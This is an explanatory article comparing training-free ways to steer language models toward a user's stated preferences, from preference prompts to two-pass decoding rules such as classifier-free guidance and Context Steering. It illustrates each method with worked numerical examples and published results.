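# Steering language models toward user preferences without training: prompts and decoding methods compared

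## What does it mean to steer a language model without training it?

A language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. Its developers train it on a large collection of text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. After that, its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, stay the same for everyone who uses it. A user who wants shorter or simpler answers usually cannot retrain the model, but can state that preference in the input. Someone with access to the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next piece of text can also adjust them as it writes. Both methods steer the model without training it.

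### From logits to text

The small pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands or more. Given the text so far, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. These probabilities are the next-token distribution.

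A good running example is the request "Explain Newton's second law", with or without the extra sentence "I am a toddler", from *Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). Suppose the answer so far reads "Newton's second law is about" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The numbers below are invented.

| Next token | Logit, question only | p_0 | p_c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| force | 3 | 0.665 | 0.300 | −0.80 |
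| acceleration | 2 | 0.245 | 0.050 | −1.59 |
| pushing | 1 | 0.090 | 0.650 | +1.98 |

The column p_0 is the unprompted distribution, the model's output when the input contains the question but not the preference. The column p_c is the prompted distribution, the output when the input also contains the preference text c, here the sentence about the toddler. The last column is the log ratio, d = log p_c − log p_0, which uses natural logarithms and measures how much the preference text raises or lowers each token's log probability. "Pushing" becomes about seven times as likely, so its d is close to 2, while "acceleration" drops to a fifth of its original probability, so its d is negative.

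Decoding is the procedure that turns these distributions into text. The program picks a token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. An early choice therefore affects everything after it. An answer that opens with "pushing" will probably go on to mention toy cars, while one that opens with "acceleration" will probably go on to give an equation.

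Most decoding procedures also have a setting called temperature, which divides all the logits before the softmax. At temperature 1, the unprompted probability of "force" is 0.665, as in the table. At 0.5 it rises to 0.87, and at 2 it falls to 0.51. Low temperature makes the output more predictable and high temperature makes it more varied, but neither changes how the tokens rank by probability. "Pushing" stays in third place at every temperature, so temperature alone cannot adapt the word choice to a toddler.

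### Why pooled feedback leaves individuals unserved

Many chat models get their general manner from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators pick the better of two answers to the same question. Engineers use these choices to fit a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score regardless of who reads it, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. They usually fit the reward model using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores.

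When annotators disagree, that score has to combine their views. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data and evenly drawn pairs, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, which is the share of comparisons an answer wins, averaged over its rivals and over the annotators. Suppose 60% of annotators rank a short answer first, a medium one second and a long one third, while the other 40% rank them medium, long, short. The short answer wins 60% of its comparisons. The medium answer wins 40% against the short one and 100% against the long one, which averages to 70%. Training then favours the medium answer, although most annotators put the short one first.

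Minorities can lose much more than that. Siththaranjan and his co-authors imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users gain a little, but poorer students lose information they need to pay for college.

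*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines a weaker requirement, that such training satisfy users on average, and finds that RLHF does not reliably meet it. RLHF in effect builds one "mythical" representative user. In the worst cases, the best achievable average satisfaction exceeds what RLHF achieves by a factor that grows exponentially as people's choices follow their tastes more closely. This worst-case bound does not estimate the typical gap. Even a method that achieved the best possible average would give every user the same model.

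To measure how much real users differ, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked models separately by the votes of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the pooled ranking was 0.43 under Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and 0.04 under Bradley-Terry. They interpret this as dramatic divergence, which seems somewhat overstated because the users averaged only 59 queries each, spread over some 20 models. A ranking built on so few votes would look erratic even for a user whose taste matched the crowd's. The large gap between two standard ratings of the same votes also makes the result harder to interpret.

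In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among four answers to everyday chatbot requests. Three of the four covered a range of values, for instance from traditional to secular. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 language models nearly all fell on the secular and self-expressive side and matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

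The same work also shows why steering might work. Four answers sampled from a model in the ordinary way included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, averaged across models. Asking for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%, while raising the temperature brought no reliable gain. A language model classified the answers and agreed with hand-made labels in 80 to 91% of cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the increase is far too large for classification errors to explain. The models could produce traditional answers but rarely did so by default. Steering without training can only work where there is such a gap between what a model can write and what it usually writes.

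### Four places to intervene

One can steer a language model by changing its weights, its internal activations, its next-token distribution or its prompt. RLHF and other kinds of fine-tuning change the weights, which affects every later answer. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes between the input and the logits. *Amulet* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) cites a method called RE-CONTROL that edits activations during decoding, using an extra network that its developers first have to train.

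Changing the next-token distribution means altering the probabilities after the model computes them and before the program picks a token. This requires an open model, or at least a commercial service that returns log probabilities, as He and colleagues point out. Changing the prompt requires the least access, since anyone with a chat window can do it.

A preference prompt, a plain-language statement of how the user wants the answer to be, shifts the distribution from p_0 to p_c. Decoding methods such as Context Steering make that shift larger.

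In work on activations, a "direction" usually means a vector added to the network's internal numbers. *Linear Alignment* (Gao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "alignment optimization direction" for a change in the model's output. This change has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, recording how the preference text shifts that token. In the Newton example it would have three entries. The program recomputes it at every step of the answer and does not change the activations.

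In the strict sense, a method is training-free if it requires no further training of the language model and no separately trained reward model. Reward-guided decoding doesn't meet this definition. PAD (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), GenARM (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) and PARM (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) all leave the main model frozen but need a trained reward model to score its tokens. Chen and colleagues use the term in a looser sense and call PAD training-free because it doesn't require further training of the main model.

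Even methods that are training-free in the strict sense depend on training that someone else has already done. If a model follows instructions poorly, the preference text will barely change its probabilities, or will change them in the wrong direction. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and chose two models with a good record of following instructions for their experiments.

The preferences here are ones that a single user states. A recommendation system, by contrast, has to infer what people want from their past behaviour. Zhang and colleagues draw this contrast for Amulet, where the user supplies the preference as a prompt. *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) is likewise limited to explicit personalisation. The distinction is a little blurry, because a user may state a fact, such as "I am a toddler", and leave the model to infer the preference from it. But the user still provides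 the text, and the system doesn't use a history of clicks or other people's answers.

### KL divergence and the log-ratio reward

Several training-free methods borrow a piece of mathematics from RLHF. It begins with a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) · log( q(x) / p(x) )

The sum runs over all outcomes x. The divergence is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. When q is p_c and p is p_0, the logarithm inside the sum is d, so the divergence is the average log ratio over tokens drawn from p_c. In the Newton example, that gives 0.30 × (−0.80) + 0.05 × (−1.59) + 0.65 × 1.98, or about 0.97. Swapping the two distributions gives a different value, KL(p_0 ‖ p_c) ≈ 0.74, so the divergence is not symmetric the way an ordinary distance is.

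RLHF uses the divergence as a brake. A model that chased reward alone could drift into strange text where the reward model's scores mean little, or could collapse into a few high-scoring answers. The training therefore looks for a policy p, meaning a distribution over answers, that maximises

average reward under p − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

where p_ref is the reference model from which training starts, and β sets the price of moving away from it. This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take over from earlier work:

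p_opt(y) = p_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward of answer y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This policy is the best one because the objective can be written as β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p_opt). The first term does not depend on p, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when p equals p_opt.

The formula multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with reward. For example, if p_0 is the reference, "pushing" has a reward of 2, and the other two tokens have a reward of 0, then β = 1 raises the probability of "pushing" from 9% to 42%. Setting β = 2 penalizes departures from the reference more, so the probability rises only to 21%.

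Now take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β · log( p_opt(y) / p_ref(y) ) + β log Z

The reward equals β times the log ratio of the optimal policy to the reference, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given question. Computing this constant is infeasible because it depends on Z, a sum over every possible answer, but it cancels when we compare the rewards of two answers. Rafailov and colleagues use this identity to train a model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model.

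Training-free methods use the same identity in reverse, to get a reward from the model's probabilities. Finding p_opt would take training, so they use the prompted model, p_c, in its place. With p_0 also replacing p_ref, the reward becomes β times d. Luo and colleagues call the prompted model a proxy for an optimum that they cannot obtain.

The algebra supports this step less than it may seem to. For any two distributions that allow the same tokens, the log ratio is by construction a reward that makes the second the optimal departure from the first, whether or not that reward reflects what the user wants. If "I am a toddler" makes the model produce baby talk when the user wanted a simple explanation, d will give baby talk a high score.

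The log ratio of a whole answer is the sum of the values of d at each token. Chen and colleagues show that, for an optimal policy, the value at a single token corresponds to an advantage in the reinforcement learning sense, rather than simply to that token's share of the reward. The advantage measures how much better the prospects are after choosing the token than they were just before, including everything still to come. A dull word can therefore merit a high score because of the sentence it makes possible. A prompted model has not been trained to look ahead in this way for a particular user's benefit, so experiments are needed to test whether its token-by-token log ratios also reflect what each token makes possible later.

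## How far does stating a preference in the prompt go?

### Where the text goes and why the model acts on it

A user can state a preference in several ways. Most chat systems have a system message, a block of text that comes before the conversation and applies to every question in it. The user can also put the same words next to a single question, as with "I am a toddler" in the Newton example. A persona prompt describes a character, such as a nursery-school teacher, and leaves the model to infer how that character would explain force. With worked examples, the user pastes in a few questions with answers in the desired style, and the model continues the pattern.

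The network receives all of these as one sequence of tokens. In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) put each system message for Mistral 7B, a small open model, one line above the question, inside the same pair of markers. The model acts on such text because instruction training pairs many requests with answers that carry them out, which makes tokens that fit the request more likely. A model that has only learned to continue text might continue "Explain Newton's second law. I am a toddler" with more things a toddler could say.

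Worked examples depend less on instruction training, since a plain text model already continues patterns. URIAL, a method from 2023, gets assistant-like answers from models without instruction training by placing a few fixed example exchanges before the question. These examples are the same for everyone, so they set a general style, and a user would have to replace them with their own to get personalized answers.

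Lee and colleagues' paper is the usual citation for preference prompting, and Luo and colleagues cite it for their prompt-only baseline. The citation can mislead, because Lee and colleagues trained their model to follow preferences stated in system messages. In early tests, they had found that open models, unlike commercial ones, did not adapt to detailed system messages. They suspected that developers had trained the open models with a single generic message, such as "You are a helpful assistant". They took about 66,000 requests, had GPT-4 Turbo write three system messages for each request, each with a matching answer, and trained Mistral 7B on the result.

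Human raters then compared the new model, Janus, with others on system messages it had not seen in training. They judged its answers at least as good as those of the standard instruction-trained Mistral 7B in 75.2% of comparisons, and at least as good as GPT-4's in 66.4%. This fits the suspicion about bland messages but doesn't prove it, because Janus learned from answers written by a much stronger model, which could have improved its writing whatever the system messages contained.

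Ordinary instruction training has since become good enough for a plain preference prompt to work on small open models. Luo and colleagues tested prompts that stated four preferences at once. An LLM judge, a language model used in place of a human rater, scored the answers out of 5. The prompt raised the average score from 3.66 to 4.19 on Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 8 billion weights, but only from 2.58 to 2.78 on the 0.6-billion version.

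### Fading over a long conversation

A preference stated at the start of a conversation may have little effect on an answer much later. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called PrefEval to measure this in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* Each test begins with a preference, such as a dislike of jazz, and ends with a question, such as what to do in New Orleans, where a generic answer would probably violate that preference. Unrelated exchanges from real chat logs, up to about 100,000 tokens, separate the two. An LLM judge checks whether the final answer respects the preference. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found 5% wrong.

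Across 20 topics, the models' accuracy fell from about 80% to under 30% after five intervening turns (a turn is one user message and its reply). In a second condition, a sentence just before the question reminded the model to consider the user's earlier preferences. The table shows how often answers from the three newest models in the study respected the preference on one topic, restaurants for travellers.

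| Model | 10 turns, no reminder | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns, no reminder | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

The reminder did not repeat the preference, so the large gains at ten turns show that the models could still find it in the text but had failed to apply it without a reminder. At 300 turns the reminder no longer helped the first two models, which suggests that they could not retrieve the preference over that distance. OpenAI's o1-preview could, though it had the advantage of reasoning before each answer. In a breakdown of errors for two older models, reminders also led to more invented preferences and more unhelpful answers, including refusals for lack of context.

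All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the collapse within ten turns has not appeared in the stronger models that followed. *CAPITU* (2026), a test of instruction following in Brazilian Portuguese, adds a new constraint at each of three turns. Gemini 3 Pro complied in 100%, 99% and 96% of cases at successive turns, and GPT-5 in 100%, 91% and 97%. However, three turns is very short, and the requirements were explicit commands rather than remarks that the model had to remember and apply without being told to.

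Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, kept the explicit commands and lengthened the conversation to 50 turns. They took their commands from real chats, for example "All responses must be snarky", and discarded those that models tend to satisfy without being told. When a single command was given at the first turn and applied throughout, accuracy fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the last. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the eleven models, lost no more than 12%. The LLM judge agreed with the known correct verdict about 94% of the time, accurate enough to detect a 26% decline. But ten of the models were open and the eleventh was a lightweight commercial model, so the result may overstate the problem for the strongest systems.

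When Canaverde and colleagues replaced the command partway through, accuracy returned to its first-turn level and then declined again, often faster than before. Models therefore follow a command best when it is recent. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, found a similar effect of distance in a group of models that included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With histories of about 142,000 tokens, the models scored lower when most of the unrelated conversation came at the end, between the user's preference and the question, than when it was spread among the sessions about the user.

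Guo and colleagues also found that scores declined as the history grew, most clearly for GPT-5 and its smaller version, which had started with the highest scores. In these length tests, the synthetic users never stated their preferences outright, so the model had to infer them from several sessions, which is harder than following a plain statement. For GPT-5 at 142,000 tokens, a one-sentence reminder helped about as much as worked examples or retrieving relevant passages, and it was cheaper. At 247,000 tokens, retrieval worked best. A user who repeats the preference beside an important question avoids much of this problem.

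### The wrong amount of change

Steerability is how reliably the output changes in the direction and by the amount the user asks for. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) measured it with personas. They put one or more statements, such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work", in the system message under the heading "You abide by the following principles". They then asked the model to answer yes or no to whether it would say other statements about the same trait. They tested six small models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft on 32 traits, pushing each trait both up and down.

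Their steerability index compares the model's answers with those of an imaginary model that always sides with the trait:

index = (distance before steering − distance after steering) / distance between the two extremes

The full index measures distances between probability distributions, but percentages can illustrate it. If a model gives the agreeable answer 70% of the time and a statement in the prompt raises this to 80%, the distance from always giving that answer shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2, so the index is 0.1.

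A single statement moved Meta's Llama 3 8B by an average of 0.22 towards a trait and 0.56 away from it, and IBM's Granite 7B by 0.05 and 0.16. Some of the difference between directions follows from the formula, because a model that already gives the agreeable answer 80% of the time cannot gain more than 0.2 in that direction. Miehling and colleagues point to this skewed starting point and to a resistance to steering that varies by trait and direction. For the user, one sentence can have a large effect or almost none, depending on where the model started.

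Adding more statements usually moved the answers further, but the effect soon levelled off, and the answers from Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium sometimes moved back. The more capable models levelled off sooner. Miehling and colleagues take this to mean that capable models are easier to steer, because they need fewer statements to infer what the user wants. Levelling off early also makes intermediate settings hard to reach. Llama 3 8B answered that it loved to stir the pot and get into debates after just one statement, "I often ignore other people's needs and happiness". Two further callous statements made the answer only a little harsher.

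These results come from asking small, two-year-old models yes/no questions, so the index values are out of date. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) tested a more practical task on models up to GPT-4.1 and Qwen3. They asked the models to rewrite news articles, Reddit posts, novel extracts and plot summaries, and scored each text by formula on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each score runs from 0 to 1, so a text is a point in a four-dimensional space. We write z_0 for the original text, z* for the text the user wants, and ẑ for the model's rewrite.

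The steering error is the straight-line distance from ẑ to z*. Chang and colleagues split it into two parts, each divided by a distance to put it in proportion:

miscalibration = error along the requested direction / distance from z_0 to z*

orthogonality = error at right angles to the request / distance from z_0 to ẑ

Suppose a text scores 0.3 for reading difficulty and 0.4 for formality, and the user wants difficulty raised to 0.7 and formality left alone. The model returns a text that scores 0.5 for difficulty and 0.6 for formality. It made only half the requested change in difficulty, so miscalibration is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. It also raised formality by 0.2 in a total movement of 0.28, so orthogonality is about 0.71.

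In a test with only these two qualities and a request to change one of them, Llama 3.1 8B had an average miscalibration of 0.986, while returning the original text unchanged would give exactly 1. The model returned the text unchanged in 13% of cases, and its other rewrites overlapped heavily with the originals, which suggests that it mostly changed too little.

Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change. On the main test, which requested three changes at once, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. A better prompt helped the 8B model about as much, lowering its miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. The improved prompt gave specific editing instructions and left out a sentence telling the model not to change anything else. That sentence had apparently also weakened the changes the user did want.

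### Changes that nobody requested

Model size and prompt wording had much less influence on side effects, which orthogonality measures. On the three-change test, Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median orthogonality of the models Chang and colleagues compared, at 0.718. Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the change requested and the change made, so 0.718 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. On the simpler one-change test, Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 0.147, but a model that barely edits the text has few chances to alter the wrong thing.

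When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to make a text harder to read without mentioning formality, the text tended to become more formal as a side effect. Their formulas allow the two to vary separately, since reading difficulty depends on the length of words and sentences while formality depends on the mix of parts of speech. In most writing, though, difficult texts are also formal. The model was worse at requests that went against this association, such as making a text harder to read but less formal, with a steering error of 0.535 compared with 0.404 for requests that followed it.

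Some of these changes are acceptable. Someone who asks for a more difficult text may well expect it to sound more formal, and a parent who asks for simple words probably wants short sentences too. The changes are a problem when the user wants only one of the two, such as a lawyer who wants a clause to be shorter but not friendlier.

Prompting alone left much of the models' ability to rewrite text unused, as it did with the traditional answers that models could write but rarely offered. On the one-change test, Llama 3.1 8B's average steering error fell from 0.300 to 0.210 when Chang and colleagues drew 128 answers and kept the one closest to the target. Training the model directly on the steering error lowered it to 0.119. However, picking the best of 128 answers takes a lot of compute and requires a formula for what the user wants, which few ordinary preferences have.

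Evidence on newer models is less direct. *LikeBench* (2025) paired five models with simulated users over ten sessions of five turns each. GPT-5 had the highest overall score but often gave long answers to users who preferred brevity, and it was worse than Claude Sonnet 4 at matching the desired length. All five models had the most trouble matching users' preferences for humour and formality. GPT-5 may have missed the preference for brevity or failed to act on it, so the result does not show how it responds to an explicit request for short answers. It does suggest that even a strong model's default style can outweigh a user's preference.

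*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also reports that steering towards a single concept gets less reliable as the request becomes more specific. This is only indirect evidence about prompts, because the results depend on settings used in methods that edit activations, such as the choice of network layer.

### Sensitivity to wording

The way a user expresses a preference affects how well a model follows it. Guo and colleagues gave models the same kinds of preference in four forms, from a direct statement to hints spread over several conversations. Models scored highest with direct statements and noticeably lower with the scattered hints. They also did better with a direct statement than with an equally explicit one that came up in the middle of a longer chat. The differences were largest for GPT-5, probably because the weaker models made little use of the preferences in any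 form.

Wording still matters, even for frontier models. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (October 2026) compares how well models reason about requirements in their original wording and in explicit JSON, a format that lists information under labelled fields. On 360 tasks about preferences, GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest current models, was right 66% of the time with the original wording and 99% with JSON stating the same requirements. Claude 5 Sonnet improved only from 94% to 97%. The JSON version was more explicit as well as more structured, so the format alone may not explain the gain. These were also reasoning tasks, and a similar gap may not appear when a user asks for a simpler explanation.

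This sensitivity makes it hard for users to tell whether a poor answer is due to the model's limits or the prompt's wording. It also complicates comparisons with decoding methods, because a poorly worded prompt is a weak baseline.

### The case for prompting, and the missing dial

When a user has one clear preference and wants a single answer, few methods are more convenient than a prompt. It needs no access to the model's probabilities and adds very little computation. The user can also state conditions that would be difficult to encode any other way, such as "keep it short unless I ask for a proof", and can revise them immediately.

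Prompting also improves as models improve, without any work by the user. Some of the improvement comes from model size, as the miscalibration results show, and some from training aimed at the problem. Zhao and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 80% of PrefEval's topics and tested it on the rest. On the unfamiliar topics, the trained model followed preferences better without any reminder than the original model did with a search through the conversation. Developers can include such training in their next general model, which would make every user's prompts work better. Of the limits described here, early forgetting has shrunk the most, and errors of amount have shrunk as models have grown. Side effects had barely lessened in the models Chang and colleagues tested, and at least one leading model is still sensitive to wording.

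A prompt still has no numeric setting for how strongly a preference applies, so the user cannot adjust its strength while keeping the wording the same. In the Newton example, a parent explaining the law to an eight-year-old might want about half the shift that "I am a toddler" produced. They can write "I am eight" or "keep it fairly simple", but each new phrase produces a new distribution, and they cannot know in advance how far it will move the answer. Adding emphasis is just as uncertain. Chang and colleagues used "slightly" to ask for small changes and "much" for large ones, and counted any result in the right range as correct, yet the models often missed the range.

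## How does comparing answers with and without the preference give a steering signal?

A prompt has no numeric setting for how strongly to apply a preference. A program with access to both p_0 and p_c can add one by moving from p_0 partway to p_c or past it.

### Running the model twice

For each new token, the program runs the model twice, once with the preference in the input and once without it. It combines the two next-token distributions, picks a token and adds it to both inputs, so both runs always continue the same answer. If each run wrote its own answer, the distributions would soon differ just because the answers did. *EMO* (2026), which uses this kind of contrast to compare a revised prompt with its previous version, also shares the text between runs to isolate the effect of the prompt.

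The combined distribution q is

q(a) = p_c(a) · ( p_c(a) / p_0(a) )^γ / Z

where a is a token, γ is the steering strength, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. In logarithms, the rule adds γ times the log ratio d to log p_c. Programs usually work with the logits and compute (1 + γ) times the prompted logit minus γ times the unprompted one. The result is the same, because a logit differs from a log probability only by a constant that all tokens share, and the softmax cancels it.

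Suppose the toddler's answer so far is "To move a heavier box, you need a bigger", and only three tokens can follow. The numbers are again invented.

| Next token | γ = −1 (p_0) | γ = −0.5 | γ = 0 (p_c) | γ = 1 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| force | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| push | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| shove | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

"Shove" is the least likely token both with and without the preference, yet at γ = 4 it has a 70% chance. The preference doubled its probability, while the probability of "push" rose by only a third. Raising those ratios to the fourth power multiplies "shove" by 16 and "push" by about 3. "Shove" becomes the most likely token at roughly γ = 1.7, and as γ grows, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest ratio, however unlikely it was to begin with. That does little harm when the choice is among three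 sensible words, but in a real vocabulary most tokens would be nonsense at any given point, and the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be huge, so a large γ can favor a nonsense token.

At γ = −0.5, each token's log probability is halfway between its values with and without the preference, up to the shared constant. The parent of an eight-year-old could try this setting to get about half of the toddler effect, though the finished answer may not shift by half because early words influence later ones.

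Both runs continue the same text, so once the answer contains "little buddy" and a toy car, even the run without the preference will tend to continue in a childlike style. The two distributions should then move closer together, so the extra push should be strongest before the answer has shown whom it is for.

### What the log ratio is evidence of

An observer who knows both distributions but sees only the answer can use Bayes' rule to estimate whether the preference was in the prompt. Each token a multiplies the odds that it was by p_c(a) / p_0(a). If the odds start out even, "shove" raises them to 2 to 1 (a 67% probability), while "force" lowers them to 2 to 3 (40%). The log ratio d is the logarithm of this factor, so it measures how strongly a token indicates that the preference was in the prompt.

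Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, derive the amplification rule from this reading. They begin with the unprompted distribution and multiply it by the probability of the prompt given the text, raised to a power. Bayes' rule makes that probability proportional to p_c / p_0, which gives

q(a) ∝ p_0(a) · ( p_c(a) / p_0(a) )^(1 + γ)

where ∝ means "proportional to". This is the same rule in a different arrangement. At γ = 0 the evidence counts once, and the result is ordinary prompting. At γ = 1 it counts twice, as if the observer had seen each token two times. Sanchez and colleagues use γ for the whole exponent, so their settings are one higher than the equivalent ones here.

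The token-by-token rule is not quite equivalent to reweighting whole answers, although it is presented that way. At each step, the program divides the probabilities by a normalising constant that depends on the text so far. The rule therefore doesn't account for how much evidence the rest of the answer could supply after each token choice.

The more serious problem for personalization is that a token can reveal the preference without serving it. He and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta, to explain Newton's second law to a toddler. At a strength of 3, the model wrote as if it were bouncing the user on its knee and exclaimed "you little TODDLER you!" The phrase is strong evidence that the prompt mentioned a toddler, but it doesn't explain any physics. Likewise, if a user asks for brevity, the opening "Here is a short answer" may have a high log ratio even though it makes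 the answer longer.

The log ratio also gives no signal for text that is equally likely with and without the preference. A correct statement of the law may be just as probable in an answer for a toddler as in one for anyone else, so its d is near zero even though the user needs it. A high strength can therefore exaggerate the signs of a preference without boosting the content that every user needs.

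### From contrasting models to contrasting prompts

Researchers subtracted one log probability from another for other purposes before they used the technique for preferences. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) mention a 2015 method that used this kind of subtraction to make chatbot replies more varied, and a 2021 method that subtracted the predictions of a model trained on toxic text.

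*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), the best-known version, compares two ordinary models from the same family. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones, so the method scores each token by its log probability under a large model minus its log probability under a small one. The score has no separate term for how likely the token is. This corresponds to an extremely large γ, and the method needs a safeguard.

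Li and colleagues use a sentence about Barack Obama's birthplace to show that the log ratio alone can favor a meaningless token. The large model gives the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, and the small model gives it less than 1 in 10 trillion. Its log ratio is therefore 10.6, far higher than that of any sensible word. To exclude such tokens, they apply a plausibility cut-off that discards every token whose probability under the large model is less than a tenth of the most likely token's. When they removed the cut-off, MAUVE, a score of how closely generated text resembles human text, fell from 0.92 to 0.01. With the cut-off, human raters chose contrastive decoding as more coherent 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling, a standard method that samples from the more likely tokens.

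The cut-off also prevents unlikely pieces from outscoring obvious ones. After "unic", both models give about 99% probability to the piece that completes "unicorn", so its log ratio is close to zero. The cut-off removes every other piece, leaving this one as the only candidate.

The cut-off prevents nonsense but does little to limit exaggeration. In the box example, a cut-off of one tenth would set the minimum probability at 0.04 and keep all three words, so "shove" would still reach 70% at γ = 4. Excluding "shove" would take a cut-off above one half, which would also remove many reasonable words elsewhere.

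Later methods have kept this cut-off. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a model before and after training on preference comparisons, so its method is not training-free. It uses the cut-off because a tiny absolute rise in a rare token's probability can be a large relative one, which gives the token a misleadingly high score.

Shi and colleagues kept a single model and changed its input instead, which gives exactly the two-pass rule. They call it context-aware decoding and write α for γ. They wanted models to rely on a supplied document when it contradicts the models' training. Meta's original LLaMA, for example, still answered that Argentina had won two World Cups when given a text that listed three.

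One test by Shi and colleagues replaces the correct answer in a document with a random name and checks whether the model repeats that name. Setting α = 1 raised LLaMA 30B's accuracy from 9.6% to 37.7%. The instruction-trained FLAN-T5 11B improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%, and its accuracy on the unaltered documents fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall to the model's earlier training on those same questions. A model that already makes good use of its input has less to gain from amplification, and most current models have had instruction training.

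Later work confirmed that no single strength suits every case. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) reports that when documents seldom contradicted the models, context-aware decoding was on average 8.1% less accurate than taking the most likely token. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) warns that too much contrast disrupts the text when the model and the document agree. A token that starts at 90% probability can become at most 1.11 times as likely, while an unlikely token's probability can triple. *AdaCAD* (2024) addresses this by setting the strength for each token based on how much the two distributions differ.

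The figures come from factual questions, so they don't apply to style. But a similar mismatch can arise with preferences, for instance when a user asks an already polite model for polite answers.

### Guiding a chatbot's manner

Sanchez and colleagues came closer to personalization. They borrowed the rule from classifier-free guidance, which image generators use to make a picture follow its caption more closely. For chatbots, their baseline was the default system message, which asks for "an appropriate response", rather than a run with no instructions. They contrasted it with a version asking for, say, "a sad response". Since the two messages differ by only a word or two, the log ratio isolates the effect of asking for sadness from the general effect of having a system message.

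One test of this method used GPT4All-J, an early open chatbot, and combined 25 edited system messages with 46 user questions. Volunteers compared an ordinary answer with a guided one without knowing which was which. At a strength of 2 in the notation used here, they chose the guided answer as the better match for the system message 75% of the time and as the more relevant answer to the question 52% of the time. Relevance had therefore not declined at that strength, but it did at 3 and above.

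This is fairly good evidence that the rule can work on people's stated wishes, and the second question guards against answers that adopt the right manner but lack substance. However, the 611 votes were split across six strengths, so each had only about a hundred, and 75% is the best result of the six. Sanchez and colleagues had also noticed that chatbots of that generation often ignored changes to their system messages, so guidance had plenty of room to help.

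The best strength varied widely between tasks. On a set of Python exercises, the smallest model tested solved 11.0% on the first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at a strength of 0.1 and 8.6% at a strength of 1. Shi and colleagues found a strength of 1 useful when documents contradicted a model.

Guidance also narrows the distribution over the next token. In one analysis, the distribution's average entropy, a measure of unpredictability, fell from 5.4 to 4.7. Unlike lowering the temperature, which also reduces entropy, guidance changed the order of the most likely tokens, as when "shove" changes rank in the box example.

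*Preference Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) includes the preference in both runs. The method identifies the attention heads (parts of the network that carry information between tokens) that contribute most to personalized output, switches them off in the second run, and amplifies the difference this makes.

### Context Steering and its dial

Context Steering applies the two-pass rule to facts and preferences that a user supplies. He and colleagues define a contextual influence function, which for each token is

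F(a) = logit of a with the context − logit of a without it

and then add λ · F(a) to the logit with the context. Their λ is therefore the steering strength γ. In one passage on probabilities, they print a version of the rule that starts from p_0 in place of p_c, which would make λ = 0 remove the context altogether. Their main equation and their examples use the version given here.

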